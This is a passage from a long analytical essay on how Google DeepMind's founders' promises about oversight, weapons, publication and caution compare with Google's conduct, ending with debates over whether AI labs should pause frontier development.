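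Huppert had a point, since a director who loses a vote usually has to keep quiet about it. But a company can ignore public criticism much more easily than a vote. In June 2018 the panel urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet, and that November Google announced that it was taking over the Streams team.

The partner hospitals got three days' notice, according to documents released under freedom of information law. In 2016 Suleyman had written that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind told Hodson that moving Streams to Google did not mean Google could use the data for its other products, and that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. Google then dismissed the panel, saying that a body set up for a British unit didn't suit a global business.

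Unlike the panel, the hospitals had a legal right to object. Most eventually moved their contracts to Google, but Yeovil District Hospital chose not to. The regulator also had legal powers, and the Royal Free had to change its practices. Of these outside checks, Google could close only DeepMind's own panel, which was the one that had foreseen the problem.

### The attempt to leave Google

The founders' plan for DeepMind as a whole was much bolder. Parmy Olson, who reported on it for the Wall Street Journal and later wrote the book *Supremacy*, told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that they spent several years trying to separate from Google. They wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest corporation", a new kind of organisation that Olson likens to a charity or a UN body. An ethics board of eminent outsiders would govern it if it ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached Barack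 Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the UN and various universities, and Olson says some agreed to serve.

This would have avoided the trouble at SpaceX, because former politicians rarely start rival AI laboratories. They would have needed a lot of technical help, and voters would not have chosen them for the job. But they would have had public reputations to protect and would not have needed a salary from Google, so they could have refused a release more easily than an employee could.

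*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that DeepMind's leaders also considered a partial spin-out and the legal structure that nonprofit groups use. In a partial spin-out, Google would have kept some of its shares, and its power would have depended on how many votes they carried. British nonprofits often have no shareholders, so Google would have had no shares with which to vote out the directors, though it could still have threatened to stop funding DeepMind.

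Google seems to have come fairly close to accepting. Olson writes in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation* that Hassabis got it to agree to let DeepMind become something like a non-governmental organisation. But in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's summary of Olson's Wall Street Journal story. The founders had reasoned that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after it had put so much money into the company.

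DeepMind did not deny the talks. Its spokesperson said it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet over the years, and that it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Olson describes an attempt to leave Alphabet, but the phrase "within Alphabet" makes the plan sound like an ordinary reorganisation.

### Oversight from inside

Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would now oversee DeepMind's work. This was nearly the reverse of what the founders had wanted in 2014, when they tried to restrain Google. According to The Verge, the Wall Street Journal's story did not mention what had happened to the original ethics board.

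DeepMind also created other bodies of its own. In October 2017 it launched an "ethics and society" unit to study how new technologies affect the public, as *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. Its internal ethics board discussed whether to publish the Chinchilla research in 2022. By 2025 Legg was leading an AGI Safety Council that made recommendations on safety.

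Members of internal bodies like these can see a plan months before the public does, and they know the models well enough to notice a flaw that Obama or Gore would miss. But these bodies can't do the job the founders intended for an outside board, which was to refuse Google something it badly wanted.

Olson calls the boards that Hassabis and Altman set up "a whitewash". That is a fair description of what the boards achieved, but it is too harsh on Hassabis's motives. A man who only wanted good publicity would hardly have spent years trying to take DeepMind away from Google. Olson herself told Hendrix that she saw no real Machiavellian intent in either man.

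DeepMind's independence always depended partly on informal protections. In 2019 Hodson listed among them the researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, the good publicity DeepMind brought Google, and Page's personal sympathy. Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive that December. In 2026 several leading researchers left and Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

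Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) quoted engineers who feared that the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. One engineer said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Google disputes that power is shifting to its California headquarters and says DeepMind will keep its research autonomy. That may be true, but Google could later withdraw that autonomy.

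### What Hassabis says now

Perrigo interviewed Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in April 2025. By then Google had dropped its wider pledge not to build AI for weapons and was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the military ban to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis said.

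One reason he gave was that the world had become much more dangerous, and he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win. He also argued that a ban at Google would no longer keep AI away from armies, because capable open models were available to everyone. Finally, he thought Google had a moral duty to help with specialised work that few others could do, such as cyber defence and protection against biological attack.

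These are serious arguments for working with democratic governments, especially on cyber defence. But he also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. This is hard to accept, because a promise to weigh the benefits leaves open a choice that a promise never to sell to an army rules out. The founders asked for a ban in 2014 presumably because they didn't want to rely on Google's judgement in each case, and they now have to.

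His answer also omits the ethics board and the Review Agreement. He defended the decision to work with armed forces but did not say who had released Google from its promise, or whether anyone outside the company had a chance to object.

### Money or ownership?

One explanation, which Olson broadly accepts, is that the founders gave up outside oversight in return for computing power. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million. It lost £282 million that year and £477 million in 2019. An independent DeepMind would have needed someone else to cover such losses, probably another technology giant or a government, and either would have wanted some control in return.

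OpenAI's history supports this explanation, because OpenAI came under the same pressure without being a subsidiary. It started as a nonprofit with no parent company, which is roughly what DeepMind's founders wanted, but it needed so much money that it created a for-profit arm and took billions of dollars from Microsoft.

The founders thought they had secured both the money and the oversight in 2014, and they kept pressing for the oversight for seven more years. "Gave up" therefore overstates how deliberate the bargain was.

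The other explanation is that no subsidiary can bind its parent. This fits the health panel well, because Google could close it without anyone's permission, but it is too strong as a general rule. A parent can bind itself by giving someone else the right to enforce a promise, as Reuters did with its special share. OpenAI's nonprofit origins had a similar effect. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions because the law made them responsible for protecting charitable assets. No public official had that kind of power over DeepMind.

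Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind, and the founders could do little about it because they depended on Google's money. Their best chance to secure limits came in 2013, when DeepMind still had cash in the bank and Hassabis could have refused to sell without a special share or a trust. By 2021 the founders were asking Google to give up control of a laboratory it had funded for years, and they had little leverage except the threat to leave.

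## How does Google's conduct since 2023 compare with these statements?

Google has directly contradicted its leaders' statements on weapons, and it came close to doing so on publishing safety results. Much of its other conduct since 2023, such as the rush to catch up with OpenAI, is awkward for Hassabis and Legg but breaks no promise, partly because many of their statements are too general to break. Almost any release that turns out well is consistent with "not moving fast and breaking things", whereas a pledge not to build weapons rules out particular contracts.

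It also matters who was speaking. Hassabis's advice to the field doesn't bind Google, and he didn't control everything Google did. These are the main events in order:

| Date | What Google did | Statement it bears on | Google's explanation | How well they fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Opened its chatbot Bard to the public | Hassabis, 2022: don't move fast and break things | Bard was an experiment | Uneasily, though Hassabis didn't run Bard |
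| April 2023 | Merged its two main AI laboratories | The same | To speed up progress, responsibly | Uneasily |
| February 2025 | Dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Hassabis, April 2025: "nothing's changed about our principles" | Democracies should lead in AI | Contradiction |
| March 2025 | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | Google's promises of 2023 and 2024 to publish one | The release was experimental | Broke the spirit of the promises, which set no deadline |
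| April 2025 (reported) | Delayed some research papers | Hassabis, 2023: "use the scientific method" | New rules keep publication possible | Uneasily |
| April 2026 | Let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work | The founders' 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons | Supports national security, as other companies do | Contradiction if the Pentagon uses Gemini in such weapons |
| August 2026 | Moved Hassabis out of daily management | Hassabis: AGI needs the most care as it gets close | Frees him for the big picture | Uneasily |
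| September 2026 | Withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public | Hassabis: understand a system before deploying it | Safety concerns | Well |

### The race to catch up

In the autumn of 2022, DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow, which it had described in a paper but not released. Hassabis was considering a private trial for 2023. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023.

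That April, Bloomberg reported that employees testing Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI review team had overruled her staff's view that Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the list to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch. This looks a lot like the behaviour Hassabis had criticised a few months before, although Bard came from Google's side of the company and he was still running DeepMind as a separate laboratory.

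The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023 made Hassabis responsible for Google's most advanced models. Pichai (2023) said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In his own message, which Google DeepMind published, Hassabis promised to work in a bold and responsible way and announced a new Scientific Board to oversee the direction of research.

Google kept reorganising for speed. Google's *Building for our AI future* described changes in April 2024 as part of an effort to "improve velocity and execution". That October, the team behind the Gemini app, the successor to Bard, joined Google DeepMind, partly to allow "fast deployment of our new models", according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. The move put Hassabis in charge of a consumer product as well as the research behind it.

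Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, seemed proud of the laboratory's faster pace. On a podcast in April 2026, he said it had caught up with its rivals by working with the focus and speed of a start-up, according to *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup*. The Times of India's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* reports that he called the competition "ferocious".

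The main Gemini releases were:

- **December 2023**: Gemini 1.0.
- **February 2024**: Gemini 1.5.
- **December 2024**: Gemini 2.0.
- **March 2025**: Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **November 2025**: Gemini 3, which did so well that OpenAI declared a code red of its own.
- **May 2026**: Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June. In early August it was still unreleased.
- **September 2026**: Gemini 4 Argon, at first for a restricted group of users.

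The gap between whole-numbered generations shrank only from about twelve months to ten, so Google has not sped up its releases as much as its memos might suggest. Its spending has grown much faster. Alphabet's capital spending was $32.3 billion in 2023. It had nearly tripled by 2025, and the company expected it to roughly double in 2026. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the investment pushed Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, below zero for the first time since the company went public in 2004. Alphabet's quarterly revenue had meanwhile risen 24% to $120 billion. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, and Alphabet said in October that it had passed 1 billion.

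None of this contradicts Hassabis's case for caution, because a company can work quickly and still test properly. A release that Google should have understood better first would count against it, and Gemini's image generator is one clear example. In February 2024, it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tried to stop the model from always drawing white people, and hadn't checked how this affected historical scenes. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Hassabis said the feature would be back within a few weeks, but it took about six months.

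Here Google built first and fixed later, an approach Hassabis had called a "hacker mentality". But the mistake was embarrassing rather than dangerous, and Google could undo it by switching the feature off. Hassabis's argument for caution is mainly about irreversible harms, so the episode is better evidence of weak testing than of hypocrisy.

Three engineers told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because Google had neglected the model's coding abilities. One said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that some company sources blamed low morale for the delays. Google told Nolan that it was testing the model and that its teams were working on coding. Nobody in these accounts says that Google delayed the model because it was unsafe.

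### Research papers and safety reports

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish research. Generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern chatbots. The company replied that its policy updates preserved its teams' ability to publish, and that it still released hundreds of papers a year.

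Hassabis had given some warning of this in late 2022, when he told TIME that DeepMind might have to think about "freeloaders" who read everyone else's research and contribute nothing. Secrecy can also be a form of caution, and DeepMind's ethics board had considered it for that reason with Chinchilla. If Google had delayed only methods that would help careless developers, the policy would fit Hassabis's statements quite well.

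But the reported reasons were mostly commercial. According to the Financial Times, the company had stopped one paper that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had blocked another on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile. A person close to the company said that it did not block papers on security flaws and had a policy for disclosing them responsibly. The claim about the Gemini paper rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, Google suppressed evidence about the safety of its own product. That would contradict Hassabis's call to use the scientific method, since a scientist shouldn't withhold a result because it makes the product look bad.

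The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is easier to judge because the dates are public. Google researchers helped invent the model card, a short document in which a developer describes what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety results, on all significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also committed to being open about how it assesses risk and what part outsiders play.

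Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, however, anyone could use the model for free. A six-page card appeared on 16 April, and outside experts complained that it contained little about safety. Google later published fuller results, which showed that the model had crossed the Frontier Safety Framework's early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

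In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. Google DeepMind answered that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Neither set of commitments included a deadline, but that gives Google only a weak, technical defence. A safety report is most useful to the public when the model comes out, and a promise to publish one means little if a developer can avoid doing so by calling a free product experimental. Still, a late report doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. Google may have privately met Hassabis's own standard that developers should understand a system before they deploy it.

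Google did better with Gemini 3 in November 2025. That month it published a model card and a separate report on the results under its safety framework, and named outside organisations that had tested the model. The 2026 Argon report went further, with sections on outside testing and on whether the model recognises when it is being tested. Google may have become more willing to publish, but regulation probably also helped. In the summer of 2025 Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most powerful models to give regulators a safety and security report.

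### Weapons and the armed forces

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the principles barred Google from building AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

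The same year, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and DeepMind itself signed a public pledge not to help anyone make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without a human decision.

Managers were still relying on the principles in 2024. That May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with armed forces. According to TIME, DeepMind's chief operating officer told staff that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

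Eight months later Google removed both prohibitions. Manyika and Hassabis announced the change on 4 February 2025, near the end of *Responsible AI*, a Google post mostly about its annual report and safety framework. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. They did not say that they were dropping a pledge on weapons. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

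Two months later, Hassabis, then chief executive, told Perrigo that nothing had changed about Google's principles, although he had helped to announce the new version as an update. The old principles had contained both his test of benefits against risks and the prohibitions, and Google had deleted the prohibitions. Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed this out in an internal channel. His verdict that "Both statements cannot be true" seems right.

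The change soon affected Google's work with the Pentagon, which already used Gemini on unclassified systems under a $200 million contract. In April 2026 they extended the contract to classified networks, which the armed forces use for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reports that the contract includes language against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but that this language is advisory, and that the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings.

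More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, had written to Pichai asking him to refuse classified military work. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google could not monitor its models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon. They wrote that such uses could occur "without our knowledge" (Quartz, 2026). The letter may have come too late to affect the decision, since it became public on Monday 27 April, the same day to which Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* dates the new contract terms. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with 2018, when Google gave in to its employees.

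Google's spokesperson said the company was proud to be part of a broad group of companies supporting national security, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had indeed made similar deals. Companies could refuse, but they risked losing military business. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

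Google has also turned down military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The two decisions can be partly reconciled, because the 2025 post said Google would consider whether a project needed special development or relied on general-purpose technology. A drone swarm needs special development, unlike a Gemini subscription. But a general-purpose model can also do specialised work. For example, an officer could ask Gemini to rank 200 possible targets without Google having to build a targeting system.

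Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that under the 2014 agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". That wording is broader than a ban on weapons, and the deal plainly does what Google agreed not to do. It is harder to say whether the deal breaks the 2018 pledge. Hassabis could argue that selling an army a general-purpose model doesn't support autonomous weapons any more than selling it trucks would. That defence would fail if the Pentagon used Gemini in such a weapon, and under the terms Google accepted, the company might never find out whether this had happened.

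There is also a democratic argument for the deal. Hassabis says technologists alone shouldn't settle the big questions about AI, and an elected government has a better claim than Google's managers to decide how a country defends itself. But voters can't judge classified uses, and people targeted by weapons have no vote. In 2023 Hassabis and four other executives wrote that AI's developers must "collectively earn public trust", and that governments and citizens would also have to work on getting AI right (Manyika, Dean and colleagues, in *Why we focus on AI*). Turner learned of the Pentagon deal from a group chat, and says Google never announced it internally.

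Turner had tried to give Google an alternative, a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never replied. Turner says in his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), that Google's restrictions were weaker than OpenAI's, and that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign. He left on 9 June 2026. Hassabis had told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table to help decide safety questions, and Turner asks what that seat has achieved. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but outsiders can't check this.

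Others left for similar reasons. René Mayrhofer, a Google security director, resigned in June 2026. He wrote that he was a pacifist and would not work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. He also complained, "None of this is being debated or communicated within the company" (Business Today, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and also left.

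In May, employees in London began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides disagreed about which staff the union would represent. Google said it would keep negotiating in good faith.

### Who now decides on releases

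Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that his move to the chairmanship on 5 August 2026 had been at least a year in the making and that nobody had forced him out. They said he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, his eventual successor, had become Google's chief AI architect in June 2025 and reported directly to Pichai from then on, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). In the memo announcing that appointment, Pichai said the company had to "shift into a new gear", according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*.

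In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis gave staff different reasons for the change. Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work", and said Google had to keep moving fast. He also called Hassabis's new work on the future of AGI vitally important. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close, that it was critical to get the next steps right, and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. He added that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

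For perhaps a year before August 2026, Hassabis was calling for caution in public as chief executive while handing over the models to someone else. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, the app and the research behind them, and reports to Pichai. Google DeepMind's governance body still has to approve the safety case for a risky model, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai are the executives with the most direct control over Gemini's schedule, while Hassabis advises.

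In his own memo, Kavukcuoglu promised to keep building AI responsibly, then said that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity". Hassabis seems unlikely to have used those words in 2022. The Financial Times, as quoted by SmarterX, described a shift of control from London to Silicon Valley, with "commercial urgency" eclipsing DeepMind's research culture. One Google executive told Albergotti that the new arrangement should speed up AI development.

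None of this contradicts Hassabis's statements. He can reasonably believe he will do more good by working on standards and talking to governments than by supervising another Gemini release. But he has said for years that the final steps to AGI need the most care, and he gave up direct control of the models just as he thought those steps were beginning. If he was the main reason to expect Google to be careful, that reason is now weaker. Hassabis could still object if he thought a model was unsafe, and Pichai would find it embarrassing to overrule him in public.

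Around that time, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: rivals were offering a lot of money, some colleagues hoped to get rich when those companies went public, and people were exhausted. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Long hours are also a safety concern, since tired engineers make mistakes.

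### Staff who warned about safety

Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September 2026. He said that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent widespread harm was running out. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) described him as the latest of several researchers to speak out. 凤凰网科技's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026) reported that he was optimistic that AI could still develop safely and had joined BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people in AI safety. Google had not commented when that report appeared.

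A colleague, Josh Engels, left at about the same time and warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. *AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chughtai also worried that AI was improving faster than researchers could learn to align it.

These warnings are more about the field than about Google. In these reports, neither man accuses the company of skipping a test or hiding a result, and Chughtai's fear is close to the statement on extinction that Hassabis and Legg signed in 2023. Legg also said in September 2023 that capabilities must not get ahead of safety. The resignations are uncomfortable for Google because the people leaving were hired to work on these risks, and at least one of them decided he could do more about them elsewhere.

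### What Google has shared, tested and held back

Google has also done many things consistent with its leaders' statements. Google (2025) says it published more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety. Shah and colleagues' long safety plan came out the day after the Financial Times reported the new limits on publishing, so the company was still willing to share some safety work. In July 2023, Google set up the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop common safety practices, according to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023).

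The number of papers is a weak measure, because one good method for detecting deception could be more useful than a hundred minor studies. The testing is stronger evidence. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3. It also paid or invited specialist firms to make their own assessments, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Google (2026) says that automated systems attack its products to find weaknesses while human experts supervise, but outsiders can check this less easily because the description is Google's own.

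AlphaFold remains the best example of Google sharing something valuable, but its later history is more mixed. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website that limited how many predictions a scientist could make each day. Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug company that Hassabis runs, had a commercial interest in the same technology. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and that November Google DeepMind released the code and made the model's weights available to academics on request.

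Google's smaller Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download, had passed 900 million downloads by August 2026. Releasing the weights lets independent researchers study the models directly, but it is less obviously cautious, because Google can't withdraw a model once people have copies.

Google's decision to withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the general public is the clearest case of the company putting caution ahead of a product launch. The decision is more impressive because Google was behind its rivals and under pressure from investors. But one restricted release is a short record, and Google may have wanted to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity as well as misuse.

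### How Google compares with its rivals

Two organisations have graded the leading companies on safety. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on about 35 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models and whether it protects whistleblowers. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, and the institute averages the grades.

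SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' published policies for managing risk. It uses standards from other dangerous industries to assess how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A score of 100% would mean that a company's policies met all of SaferAI's criteria.

| Company | Safety Index, December 2024 | Safety Index, July 2025 | Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
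|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | 20% |
| xAI | D− | D | D | 18% |
| Meta | F | D | D | 22% |

Google DeepMind improved steadily on the index but stayed behind Anthropic and OpenAI throughout 2025. SaferAI put it below Meta as well, which shows how much a company's ranking depends on the method. SaferAI gives credit for a well-written policy even if the company follows it badly, while the index also covers what a company has done.

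Both methods give credit for disclosure, so they may underrate a company that tests carefully but discloses little. Google could be such a company, although its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro gives it little reason to object to lower grades for not disclosing. The grades also predate the classified Pentagon contract, the change of leadership and the restricted release of Argon.

In both 2025 editions of the index, no company got more than a D for existential safety, which covers whether it has a credible plan for keeping control of AI at least as capable as humans. Of the areas graded, this is the closest to Hassabis's standard of understanding a system before deploying it. The companies ranked above Google overall were also trying to build AGI, and the panel didn't think they had such a plan either.

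## Why do they stay in the race, and when would they slow down?

Hassabis and Legg expect somebody to build AGI whatever Google does, and they want careful people to be among those who do. Hassabis has said he would support a pause if every other developer joined. In September 2026 he backed a rival's call to slow down, and Legg said it was worth considering. But neither man has said what would make Google slow down first, or how anyone could check that the other labs had stopped.

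### The case for staying

If Hassabis had persuaded Google to close its AI laboratories in April 2023 instead of merging them, OpenAI and Anthropic would have hired many of the researchers within weeks. AGI might have come a few months later, from an industry with one fewer large safety team. Hassabis would have become a famous critic with no access to the best models, and prime ministers would have had less reason to talk to him.

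This defence rests on three claims: AGI is coming anyway, a careful lab at the front can influence the others, and a lab that stops alone changes little.

Hassabis made the first claim in February 2025, when he told Axios that "powerful agentic systems are going to be built" because they would be so useful to the economy and science. Legg came close to making it in December 2025, when he considered what researchers should do if global competition made superintelligence impossible to stop.

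A useful technology is hard to stop, but a prediction that AGI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling when it comes from people whose company spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Dave Karpf, an American scholar of technology and politics, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

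The claim also doesn't cover timing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that even an extra year or two before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If he is right, Google could accept that AGI is coming and still do a lot of good by helping to delay it.

The second claim explains why Hassabis wants a say on safety. Constantin reported that Legg and his fellow directors of the DeepMind Institute called this "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely", which presupposes that "we" will build it.

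Amodei has explained in more detail how such influence might work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Good practices do spread between labs, but they have not always started at Google. Anthropic published a policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out the following May. This supports the claim that a leading lab can shape norms, but it also suggests that Google could have adopted this one even if it had been further behind in the race.

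A more serious problem is that every lab can say the same. Musk could have said it when he backed OpenAI, and so could Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021 to build AI more carefully. Each new lab gave the existing ones another competitor to keep up with, which is why Google and later OpenAI declared code reds.

Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says a company that isn't leading can still influence others, though less strongly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that a company which races towards superintelligence to set a good example encourages others to race too, and that this isn't worth it if the example isn't good enough. The same objection applies to Google. To answer it, Hassabis would have to show that his influence on other labs has done more good than Google's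 competition has done harm, and he has never publicly tried to.

Hassabis put the third claim most forcefully in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He refused to sign. He told his biographer, Mallaby, that a pause was no use unless the whole world joined it, including China, and asked, "Who would have monitored it?" At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the BBC asked whether he could slow down to give specialists more time. He said his company could contribute but was only one participant, according to Malay Mail (2026).

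Some evidence suggests that a short delay by one lab achieves little. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to the group's model (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also continued its other research, so we can't infer much from this figure about what would happen if a major lab stopped completely.

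Google is also a bigger participant than most. It designs its own AI chips and supplies them to competitors, including Anthropic, which agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. If Google stopped building frontier models and stopped renting out chips for that purpose, other labs would have to slow down, at least until they found replacements. The commercial sacrifice would be enormous, and shareholders might well remove the managers who tried it, but neither shows that stopping would be pointless.

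### Could a pause make things worse?

In 2023, Hassabis raised another objection, which would apply even if everybody paused. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium on AI during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a talented programmer might have the power of a data centre on a home computer. Hassabis called the current race "insane", but said that at least it had only a few leading developers, who all knew one another. After a moratorium, he said, the world would depend on "random actors".

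This is a good argument against a long pause that covers only software. It is much weaker against the six months in the letter, since home computers don't improve nearly that fast. During a longer pause, governments could also limit the production of AI chips. Safety researchers would keep working, so the programmer in the example might have much better methods for controlling the system.

Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, but for a different reason. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to understand. On this view, Hassabis could consistently have refused a pause in 2023 and supported one in 2026. Hassabis's own argument about home computers doesn't explain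 the change, because chips would keep improving during the later pause too.

### From refusal to a conditional yes

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started one outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

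The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic Offices* reported a weaker demand, saying Trazzi wanted a promise not to release new frontier models if the other labs agreed to pause. A lab could keep that promise while privately training stronger models and using them to design their successors. Trazzi's own statement asked Hassabis to say publicly that development would stop.

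The request was modest for a hunger strike, because Google would not have had to act until its competitors agreed. Some critics thought this made the promise worthless, since the competitors would never agree. Trazzi thought the promises themselves could lead to agreement: "If enough of those leaders say it publicly, then you get global coordination."

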